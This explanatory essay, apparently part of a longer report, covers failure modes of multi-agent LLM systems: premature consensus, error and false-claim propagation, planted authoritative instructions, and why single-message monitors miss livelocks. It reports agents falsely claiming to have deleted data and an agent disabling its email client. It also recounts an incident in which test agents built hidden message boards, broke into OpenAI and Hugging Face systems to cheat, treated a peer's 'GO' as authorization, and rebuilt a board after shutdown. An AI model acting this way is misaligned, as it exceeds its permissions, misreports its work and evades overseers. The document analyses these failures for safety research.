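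A few of the conflicts were real. FrescoBot shortened links that contained the same text twice, but Mathbot wrote its links in the longer form every time it updated its lists of mathematical topics. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone pointed out the conflict and a developer fixed it. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, though its comments still described the edits as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT kept restoring the deleted parts, and the two bots made 41 reverts on one article in four days and 396 across all the affected pages.

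Repetition alone could not have identified these conflicts. Geiger and Halfaker also narrowed their analysis to reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots with more than one revert on the same page. About 30,600 reverts met both criteria, but about 90% of them were routine work. The other 3,007 were known conflicts, were explicitly labeled as reverts, or had no clear explanation.

Repeated exchanges can also be a sign of progress. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) identified 32 pull requests by AI agents in which reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent revised its code in response. The projects accepted 30 of them.

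### Discussions that settle on a wrong answer

Agents can also stop disagreeing too soon. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 group tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. The groups usually had three, five or seven agents, mostly running on small and mid-size open-weight models. In most tasks, the agents first answered alone, then saw each other's answers, reasoning and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to four more rounds. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and 3,211 of these failures involved more than one round of discussion.

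A language model summarized each of the 3,211 failed discussions and wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong, citing evidence from the transcript. The researchers sorted these descriptions into six broad categories and used clustering to find further types among those that did not fit. A discussion could receive several labels. To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed discussions, at first without seeing the categories. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched a specific label. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 when compared with the annotators' agreed labels. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and unwarranted labels.

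| Label | Meaning | Share of the 3,211 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | Agents keep a flawed interpretation after a correction appears | 62.1% |
| Premature consensus | Agents agree without independently checking the answer | 59.6% |
| Oscillating consensus | The group keeps switching or splitting between answers | 26.0% |

Errors peaked in the second round, just after the agents first saw each other's answers. Mistakes in individual reasoning were more common in the first round, and failures to correct a mistake were more common later. The agents also grew more confident as they talked, and their confidence rose almost twice as much in discussions that ended in a wrong answer as in those that ended in a correct one.

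Pitre and colleagues examined what happened when an agent in the minority was right at the start. These figures are shares of all discussions, including successful ones.

| Agents in the group | Minority was right and the group ended right | Minority was right and the group ended wrong | Share of these cases that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 59% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 78% |
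| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 88% |
| All | 5.8% | 13.5% | 70% |

A lone agent with the right answer has more opponents in a larger group. The larger groups also contained different models, so group size may not explain the whole trend. Overall, discussion changed the majority's answer from wrong to right more often (20.7% of discussions) than from right to wrong (3.6%).

All 3,211 discussions failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often discussion fails. The overall failure rate was 48.5%, but that depends on the questions and models the researchers chose. The labels are also limited because a feature that is common among failures may be common among successes too. Pitre and colleagues, who also used their labels to train an early-warning system, therefore examined 500 discussions that ended correctly. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of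 the successes and 71% of comparable failures, while reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group.

Even these two rates don't show how often early agreement leads to a wrong answer in a particular system, because that also depends on how often the system fails. If half of its discussions fail, the rates imply that 78% of discussions with premature consensus end wrong, but if only 5% fail, the figure is 16%. The difference between the two rates is also probably too large, because the model that labeled the failures was told they had failed, whereas the one that labeled the successes was not told the outcome.

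### Three agents with one opinion

Agreement is useful evidence only if the agents could have disagreed. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested how much independence survives a debate between three copies of the same model. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. The number of independent voters to which the three agents are equivalent is

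n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures on the same question. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, the three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition. In a separate three-round test, debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. For two of the models, accuracy after debate was about one percentage point higher than that of a simple vote taken beforehand, and the third showed no clear gain. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the initial majority's answer won 73% to 83% of the time.

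Agents often changed their answers before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Among the answers that changed during debate, 49% to 65% had already changed at that point, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. The arguments these agents then wrote may therefore have justified a change that had already happened. All three models had only about 8 to 10 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

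### Facts that only one agent knows

Premature agreement is especially harmful when the agents hold different information. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ana's favor, and each also knows a different point in Ben's. If every point counts equally, each agent sees a score of 3 to 1 for Ana, although the group together knows four points for Ben and three for Ana. After two agents have mentioned their points for Ben, those two still see Ana ahead by 3 to 2, and the other two see a tie. If the discussion stops there, no agent has a reason to choose Ben.

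Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on such problems, including decisions about hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes for each model. In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so most of the failures came from dividing the information among the agents.

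If all four agents had voted by coin toss, the better option would have won at least three votes in 5 of every 16 episodes, or 31%. Most groups did little better than chance, and some did worse, which is possible because the shared facts point to the wrong option. Mythos 5's score shows that the failure is avoidable. But Anthropic scored only the final votes, so it is unclear whether the weaker groups never mentioned the decisive facts or mentioned them but gave them too little weight.

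People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time discussing information they all had than facts only one member knew, and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found consistent failures in its first tests, then adapted some of the human studies for AI agents as part of a set of 65 tasks.

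### Telling agents to resist

One remedy for premature agreement is to instruct agents to hold out against the majority. This gives a correct agent more time to persuade the others, but it also lets a mistaken agent delay them for just as long. If an agent that disagrees gives way with probability p in each round, it holds out for an average of 1/p rounds, so reducing p from 50% to 10% lengthens the average from two rounds to ten.

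Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by comparing the hidden-profile test with one in which an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. In the first test, an agent has to take a single dissenting report seriously, and in the second it has to recognize when one source is unreliable. Making agents more skeptical in general would help them handle the unreliable source but make them more likely to dismiss a lone agent that is correct.

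Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, measured how suspicion affects agreement in a game where agents had to settle on one number and had no reason to prefer any particular one. They warned some groups that malicious agents might be present, though none were, and told the other groups that everyone was cooperative. With Qwen3-14B, 59.1% of the warned groups reached a valid agreement, compared with 75.4% of the others, and the warned groups took about twice as long. Some of the difference may come from the reassurance given to the other groups.

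Instructions to disagree may also change what agents write more than what they choose. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents that faced forced opposition reported leaning toward disagreement in 76.0% of cases but changed their answer in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without it. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) found that even strong instructions against convergence did not keep trading agents' portfolios distinct. The portfolios converged most at the first revision, before the system began adjusting how agreeable the agents were.

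Requiring agents to give evidence is more selective than asking them to resist agreement. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one agent review code and a second agent criticize the review. In one case, the critic found a real bug but backed down when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to say whether it agreed, disagreed on the basis of specific code, or had a concern it could not yet support. The reviewer had to answer an unsupported concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted it. Across 100 pull requests, the F1 score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533. However, Qiu and Gill had revised the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

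Requiring evidence may help agents reach agreement as well as resist it. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one set of 500 questions. When each agent had to give grounds for every claim, the share after debate was 0.4%.

The exchange between reviewer and critic still has drawbacks. On a benchmark of real software repairs, Qiu and Gill's system solved 75.2% of the problems, compared with 71.6% for an agent working alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task that called for a single new option, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a different function, and the critic did not dismiss the question as irrelevant. The main agent then made changes nobody had requested, and its repair failed the tests. The agent working alone had passed with a smaller change.

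## Errors and tool actions that compound

Agents can easily withdraw a wrong claim while they are still discussing it, but once one of them has acted on it, somebody also has to undo the action.

Suppose the company in the refund example charged its customer $40 twice, but the support agent's summary lists the second charge as $400. The billing agent calls the refund tool with that figure, so $400 leaves the company's account. A bookkeeping agent then finds a $400 refund for a $40 charge, reads the summary to find out why, and changes the charge in the ledger to $400. An auditing agent that compares the summary, the refund and the ledger finds that all three agree.

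The support agent wrote a wrong number in a sentence, and the billing agent relied on it to issue a refund through a tool call. That refund then led to a change in the ledger. Before the refund, the mistake could have been corrected by deleting one zero. Afterward, the company has to recover the money, restore the ledger and find out who else has used the figure.

Tool actions can also compound when every statement is true. For example, a billing agent might refund $40 and a support agent might credit the same $40. A rule that limits each action to $50 would allow both.

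### Fifty steps at 99 percent

A simple model shows why long chains of work are fragile. If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step task with a 99% success rate at each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
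|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 50 steps 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose agents never fail on nine out of ten tasks, but have a 10% chance of failing at each step of the tenth. The average failure rate per step is still 1%, but the agents complete about 90% of 50-step tasks because the errors are concentrated in a few of them. If every step had the same 1% risk, they would complete about 61%.

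The model also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If a reviewer repairs a share r of wrong outputs and spoils a share h of correct ones, the reliability of a step after review is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

The next table applies this to 50 steps that are each 99% reliable before review.

| Reviewer | Reliability of each step | All 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 61% |
| Repairs half of the errors, spoils nothing | 99.5% | 78% |
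| Repairs half of the errors, spoils 0.5% of correct outputs | 99.0% | 61% |
| Repairs half of the errors, spoils 1% of correct outputs | 98.5% | 47% |

Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 here, so a reviewer that rarely spoils good work can still do more harm than good. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, it may also miss the same errors, which lowers r.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

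*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how often later agents repair or spoil earlier work. Three agents answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardized exams in sequence. The planner gave a first answer, the executor answered after seeing it, and the critic saw both answers and gave the final one. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some with the same model in all three roles.

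Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of a pipeline's failure. The following totals cover all the pipelines with structured handoffs and are calculated from the study's error counts and accuracy rates.

| Planner | Questions | Wrong first answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,019 | 190 (9.4%) | 199 (9.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,019 | 308 (15.3%) | 258 (12.8%) |
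| GPT-4o | 1,346 | 403 (29.9%) | 235 (17.5%) |

The planners keep the same order from first answer to last, which supports Barrak's conclusion. But the gap between the best and the worst shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about 8, because later agents fixed many of GPT-4o's errors. They did nothing for Gemini's on balance. (The study gives two different accuracy rates for one of the Gemini pipelines, and the higher one would reduce the 199 to 190.)

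No statistical test supports the phrase "strongest predictor". The method is also biased toward blaming the planner, because it attributes to the planner any error that starts there and survives to the end, even though the executor and the critic both had a chance to correct it. The "plan" in this study is just a first answer. A real plan divides up the work, so later agents may find mistakes in it harder to see.

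The logic questions offer limited evidence of what happens when agents share blind spots. GPT-4o's first answers were wrong an average of 81 times per pipeline. When GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, 81 final answers were wrong, so adding two agents produced no net improvement. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the number fell to 55. But Claude and Gemini also did better than GPT-4o on these questions when working alone, so the improvement may come as much from their skill as from their being different models. On the exam questions, the team of three GPT-4o agents did reduce errors, from about 106 to 60.

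How well a model corrected errors also varied with its role. As executor, Claude corrected a wrong answer in 10.01% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 0.25%. The figures for Claude as critic were 3.04% and 1.90%. These appear to be percentages of all questions, because correcting so small a share of the wrong answers could not have reduced 403 errors to 235. The rates therefore depend on how many errors the previous agent left. In one of its three pipelines as executor, Claude followed GPT-4o, which left it many errors to correct.

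### When several agents read the same claim

Errors can multiply when several agents read the same output, rather than just one as in a simple pipeline. If k agents read a false output, and each adopts the error and passes it on with probability q, one carrier of the error produces kq new carriers on average. After g rounds the expected number of new carriers is (kq)ᵍ, so the error spreads if kq is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

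With four readers, the threshold for q is 25%. If q is 20%, the product is 0.8, and an error reaches five agents on average, including the one that made it. If q is 30%, the product is 1.2, and the expected number of carriers grows by a fifth each round. Even then, the error has about a 60% chance of dying out, because the first few readers may all reject it. A developer can also cross the threshold by adding readers, even if no agent becomes less careful. If q stays at 20%, going from four readers to six raises the product from 0.8 to 1.2.

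Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, developed a fuller version of this model, in which agents can also drop a claim they have adopted. The probability that agent i holds the claim in round t is sᵢ(t), and it changes as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the rate at which agents abandon the claim, and β is the probability that reading it in one agent's output leads another agent to adopt it. The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers those that newly adopt it. If agent i reads the output of three agents that all hold the claim, and β is 0.3, the probability that it adopts the claim in that round is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The formula counts the three outputs as separate chances of adoption, even if they all repeat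 one source.

While few agents hold the claim, it grows if

βρ(A) > δ

The matrix A records which agents read which others, and its spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the network feeds back. The radius is 4 for five agents that all read each other, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. If δ is 1, so that each adoption lasts only one round, the condition has the same form as kq > 1, with β in place of q and ρ(A) in place of k.

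The condition shows whether an error can multiply, but not whether it will reach the final output. In a one-way pipeline nothing feeds back, so ρ(A) is 0 and the model never predicts growth. An error can still reach every agent by moving down the line. If each of three later agents adopts it with a probability of 90%, it reaches the end 73% of the time.

To test the equation, Xie and colleagues gave five agents a random codeword and tracked it for five rounds, with 20 trials for each type of network. The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but the test is weak because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four data points. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and the fit describes how agents copy text better than how they judge a claim.

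### What happened to a planted error

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six common frameworks and gave either the first agent or the coordinator a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. Every agent ended up adopting the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but it did not reliably stop the spread.

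In teams organized around a coordinator, the spread of an error depended heavily on where it started. An error that started with the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks tested. When it started with a worker, the adoption rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The coordinator can filter out a worker's error before the other workers see it, but its own errors go to the workers unfiltered.

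These high rates depend heavily on the notice's placement in the agent's own instructions, which models normally follow. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the team's final output less than 12% of the time in almost every test, although the rate was 46.7% for MetaGPT on multi-step math problems. So the experiment shows that an error spreads easily once an agent treats it as established, but it provides much less evidence about how often agents accept a false message.

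The wording of a message also mattered. When the researchers presented the false claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final output in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. These were deliberate attacks, but an honest mistake can also seem authoritative, as when the support agent's $400 figure arrives in the usual format from the agent whose job is to supply it.

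Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively. These figures measure how much work needs correcting, but they rise almost automatically with the delay and don't show that late corrections fail more often.

One proposed remedy is a kind of trace monitor, a program that sits between the agents and records where each claim came from. It splits every message into single claims and compares each one with the claims it has already confirmed. It passes on supported claims, returns contradicted ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence, and either verifies the rest or labels them as uncertain.

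| Protection | Final outputs free of the planted claim | Outputs both free of it and usable | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, which blocks or passes whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

AGrail kept the planted claim out of most final outputs, but it usually left the team without a usable result. Removing one claim preserves the rest of the message, which other agents may need. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues let their program detect false claims but not block them. Only 3.1% of the outputs were free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

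### False entries in shared records

Unlike a false message, which affects the agents that receive it, a false entry in a shared record can affect every agent that consults the record later, often after the agent that wrote it has finished its work. The agents' shared understanding can also drift from the facts even when each new entry follows reasonably from the last.

For example, the customer might write that she expects a refund because her neighbor got one. The support agent records that she "was promised a refund", although nobody had promised her one. The billing agent reads this and notes "refund agreed, see support record". A third agent then finds entries from two departments that seem to confirm each other.

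Two entries saying that a company made a promise are no stronger evidence than one if the second is a copy of the first. Suppose an agent starts out undecided about whether the company made the promise, and such an entry is four times as likely to appear if it did. Two independent entries would raise the odds to 16 to 1, but an entry and any number of copies would raise them only to 4 to 1. An agent can tell these cases apart only if the record shows where each entry came from and the agent checks that source. Shekkizhar and colleagues never saw an agent do this check, so a fabricated entry may survive even when evidence against it is available.

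Some agents can also copy what they read into their own instructions. In the OpenClaw setup that Shapira and colleagues used, several files hold an agent's personality, operating instructions and notes on its tools. The software adds these files to the context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. If an agent copies a peer's mistaken advice into its operating instructions, it will read that advice as a rule on every later turn. The results from Xie and colleagues suggest that this matters, since the error they planted in an agent's instructions spread to nearly the whole team, while plain false messages usually did not spread. Neither study tested what happens when an error moves from a message into an agent's instructions.

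### Actions on live systems

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when such agents have real tools. Its agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could install software and change any file in their workspace.

In the case on disproportionate response, an agent faced a conflict over confidential information in an email. It had no tool set up for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client. It did not properly verify that the information was gone. The agent lost its ability to handle email without achieving its goal.

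One agent's mistaken action could easily become another agent's problem. Shapira and colleagues found that agents often reported success when the state of the system contradicted them. For instance, agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A second agent that relies on such a report might share the folder holding the information or close the request. Both agents would then be working from an account that doesn't match the actual state of the data.

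The study also includes cases of knowledge sharing between agents and of what it calls agent corruption, and it reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Agents on the same Discord server could pass on a way of working as easily as a fact. An unsafe method can do more lasting damage than a single false claim, because the receiving agent may apply it to tasks the sender never saw. Agents can also use the same channels to warn each other, and in one case they coordinated over suspicious requests.

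Shapira and colleagues write that people initiated most of the agents' actions and supplied most of the high-level direction. The conflict over the email came from outside the agent, but the agent itself came up with the solution of disabling the client.

Steps that looked autonomous often needed human help too. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, so a person might notice and tell the agent to check its email. The agents rarely planned further work themselves and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. The cases are therefore good evidence that one poorly chosen tool call can cause serious trouble and that bad practices can pass between agents, but weak evidence that such chains of events would start or continue without people.

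### Peers as a reason to continue

An agent can also base its reasoning on another agent's conduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model, on tasks that each agent was supposed to solve alone. Agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared service for software packages. Some of them then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

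The agents used a forbidden channel, so the incident goes beyond unintended failure, but it is relevant here because some of them justified continuing by what other agents did or said. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In another exchange, an agent paused because it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It had no authority to approve the action, but its message looked like an order, and the first agent took it as authorization.

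A message board also helps errors spread, because many agents can read each post. If one post reached all 1,200 agents, kq would exceed 1 even if each agent had only about a 0.1% chance of adopting and repeating it.

Agents also spread at least one misunderstanding through the board. Some had read in the test's published paper and code that a correct answer earned credit only if the agent had found it through the intended weakness. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed it would not count and said so on the board. As a result, many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. The published rule did not apply to OpenAI's version of the test, which never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the extra work could not have improved their scores.

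It is hard to tell how much the agents influenced each other. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with the same underlying model that were stuck on similar problems might have taken similar shortcuts without any encouragement. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Other agents' behavior may have helped them excuse what they were doing anyway. Anderson still warns that such failures can be highly correlated, so when one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies are likely to go wrong in the same situation.

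OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited objections, and another agent vetoed the plan.

No monitors of the agents' reasoning were running on these tests, so the incident does not show that such monitors failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that assessment after improving its monitoring methods with the benefit of hindsight.

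Other security monitoring remained on and raised alarms. An alert on June 27 led staff to discover that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day, the agents had built a new message board.

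## Why a check on one message misses these failures

Some posts on the agents' message board, such as the order to "GO", would have alarmed anyone who read them. The refund ticket contains no such message, and the failure lies only in the exchange as a whole. Reading more of the exchange would therefore help a monitor more than reading each message more carefully.

### View, cadence and score

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three components. The view is the part of the trace that the monitor reads. The cadence is the set of points at which it makes a judgment, for example after every message or only after the agent's own messages. The scoring function turns the view into a number for how suspicious the exchange looks. The operator chooses a threshold θ, and the monitor raises its first alarm at message

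t* = min{t ∈ C : sₜ ≥ θ}

where C is the cadence and sₜ is the score at message t. If no score reaches θ, there is no alarm.

A message-level check reads a single message, while a trace monitor reads the trace. Lowering the threshold makes either one more sensitive, and judging more often can trigger an alarm earlier, but neither change expands what the check or monitor can read.

### Forty rounds of acceptable messages

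Suppose one version of the refund ticket goes well. Support hands the complaint to billing (message A). Billing hands the ticket back because of the duplicate account (message B). Support then closes the duplicate account and arranges the refund (message C). A message-level check reads all three messages and raises no alarm.

In another version, support never sends C. It returns the ticket to billing with message A, billing answers with B, and they repeat this until each has sent its message forty times. The check's score depends only on the message, so it stays the same each time A or B is repeated. Both messages scored below the threshold in the successful exchange, so the check passes all eighty messages and misses the livelock.

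A lower threshold would not help, because any threshold that stops A or B in the livelock also stops it in the successful exchange. The two versions differ in the number and order of their messages and in whether C appears, and none of these differences is visible in A or B.

Real agents vary their wording, but the argument still holds if each new wording would be acceptable in some healthy exchange. Deadlock is even harder to catch this way, because a message-level check runs only when an agent sends a message, and deadlocked agents may send none.

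Reading a few earlier messages doesn't help if healthy exchanges contain repetition longer than the stretch the check reads. Suppose some tickets go through A, B, A and B before support resolves them with C. A check that reads three messages at a time will find A-B-A and B-A-B in those healthy exchanges. The livelock contains no other groups of three, so the check must pass it too.

A monitor can also miss a failure if it reads one agent's entire trace but not the other agents' traces. When billing refunds $40 and support credits the same $40, each agent's trace contains one permissible payment. The double payment appears only in the joint trace. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor watching each sub-agent separately has the same limitation as a message-level check on the joint trace. They suggest watching the orchestrator, whose trace contains every request it sends. Support and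 billing have no orchestrator, so somebody would have to merge their traces. According to Anderson, all current monitoring protocols appear to watch agents' traces individually.

### What a finite record cannot show

Even a monitor that reads the whole joint trace cannot prove that a ticket will never be closed. The reason rests on a distinction the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew in 1977 between safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. "Safety" in this technical sense covers any forbidden event, however harmless.

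As *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains, a finite record can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the formal definition. A property L is a liveness property if

for every finite trace σ, there is a continuation ρ such that σ followed by ρ satisfies L.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines a safety property as one for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable.

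"The ticket will eventually be closed" is a liveness property. However many messages have been sent, the next one could still close the ticket, so a record of the messages can confirm the property but never refute it. "The ticket will be closed within 50 turns" is a safety property, and a record of 50 turns without a closure refutes it. A trace monitor therefore needs a limit like this before it can report a livelock.

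Alpern and Schneider showed in *Defining liveness* (1985) that every property of a program's runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the customer gets exactly one refund" combines the safety property that she gets at most one with the liveness property that she eventually gets at least one. A second payment immediately shows that the safety property has failed, but a ticket that is still open never shows that the liveness property has failed, because the refund could still come.

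| Requirement | What would refute it | What a monitor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| No message contains a credit card number | One message with a card number | That message |
| The customer gets at most one refund | Two payments for the same charge | The joint trace |
| The ticket is closed within 50 turns | 50 turns without a closure | The joint trace, or a count of turns |
| The ticket is eventually closed | Nothing in a finite record | No record is enough |

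The 50-turn limit is a judgment call. If a healthy ticket has a 10% chance of closing on each turn, about 12% of healthy tickets are still open after 20 turns and 0.5% after 50. A limit of 20 would interrupt many tickets that were about to close, while a limit of 50 would interrupt few but let each livelock run longer.

Knowing how the software works can sometimes replace a limit. If two programs follow fixed rules and return to exactly the same state, they will repeat the same steps forever, as ESLint's conflicting rules would if nothing stopped them. This rarely applies to language models, because their output is partly random and the growing transcript keeps the agents from returning to exactly the same state.

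### Weak evidence and false alarms

Messages in a failing exchange sometimes do differ from healthy ones, but too slightly for any single message to matter. Suppose that a certain kind of message, perhaps one that mentions earlier correspondence, is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a stuck exchange as in a healthy one. This number is its likelihood ratio. If such messages are independent, their ratios multiply, and seventeen of them give combined evidence of

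1.2¹⁷ ≈ 22 to 1

If one exchange in a hundred is stuck, a single message of this kind raises the probability that the exchange is stuck from 1% to 1.2%. Seventeen such messages raise it to 18%, and thirty-four raise it to 83%. A trace monitor can add up this evidence, while a message-level check starts again from 1% each time.

However, messages in a loop are often near copies of each other, so each additional one adds little or no evidence, as with the false entries in a shared record. The best evidence of trouble is then the repetition itself, which a check on one message cannot detect.

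Lowering the threshold until the check responded to these faint signs would produce many false alarms. If the check wrongly flags each healthy message independently with probability α, it flags at least one message in a healthy exchange of n messages with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

| False alarms per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
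| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

To flag no more than 10% of healthy 200-message exchanges, the check could raise a false alarm on only about one message in 1,900. A check that strict will flag only messages that look very bad on their own. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster around certain topics or phrases, so they would probably affect fewer exchanges than the table shows.

The same calculation applies to checks that use a language model, which may score the same message differently from one run to the next. Given enough repetitions, such a check will probably flag one of the messages in a livelock. But it is just as likely to flag a message in a healthy exchange of the same length and kind, so a flag does not help identify which exchange is stuck.

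### When one message is enough

The argument about the refund ticket holds only if every message in the failing exchange could also appear in a healthy one. This is often not true when a conflict escalates. When Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals, some eventually planted malicious code, which a reviewer could recognize without knowing what had led to it.

If each round multiplies the force of a move by ab, a check that blocks every move above a fixed level L will stop the escalation after about

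ln(L / x₀) / ln(ab)

rounds, where x₀ is the force of the first move. In the booksellers' case, a cap of $1,000 would have stopped the increase on the ninth day after the reset, long before the price could return to its old peak. Somebody would have to know that $1,000 is too much for this particular book, and the cap would not undo the earlier increases. But it needs no record of previous prices. A livelock or circular dispute never reaches such a cap, because its messages do not become more extreme.

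A single message can also include the history of the exchange. Email replies often quote earlier messages, and an agent may pass on the whole transcript with a task. A check that reads this history can distinguish the fortieth handoff from the first, but only if the sender includes it. In the refund ticket, the support agent writes a new summary of the complaint, which can be accurate and still leave out the 39 earlier handoffs.

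Email has a more reliable method. Each server that relays a message adds a line to its header, so a message that travels in a circle keeps collecting these lines. A server can count them and reject the message if there are too many, even if it has no record of handling the message before. The technical standard for email recommends a limit of at least 100. Agent software could attach a count to every ticket and increase it with each handoff. With a limit of 20, a check could then stop the refund ticket by reading a single message.

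The hop count works because it puts a small part of the history into the message, but it has to follow the task from one message to the next. In email, it stops a message that servers keep forwarding. It doesn't stop two out-of-office programs from answering each other, because every answer is a new message with a new header. Email software prevents those loops by labeling automatic replies so that other programs don't answer them. A ticket's count would fail in the same way if support opened a new ticket each time, much as the writer agent's limit of 10 turns restarted with every new request. The count also has to be kept by the software rather than the model, because a model might omit it or copy it wrongly.

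### How a one-message monitor performed

Pramod and colleagues compared monitors with different views of about 6,200 transcripts. The harmful transcripts involve two kinds of deliberate misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that are each meant to look innocent. The original attacks had three to thirteen requests. In a prompt injection attack, malicious instructions arrive in a tool's result, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

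The monitor in the table is Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google. AUC is the probability that a random harmful transcript gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Caught" is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged while flagging at most 10% of benign ones. "In time" is the share whose first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the goal. The two shares can come from different thresholds.

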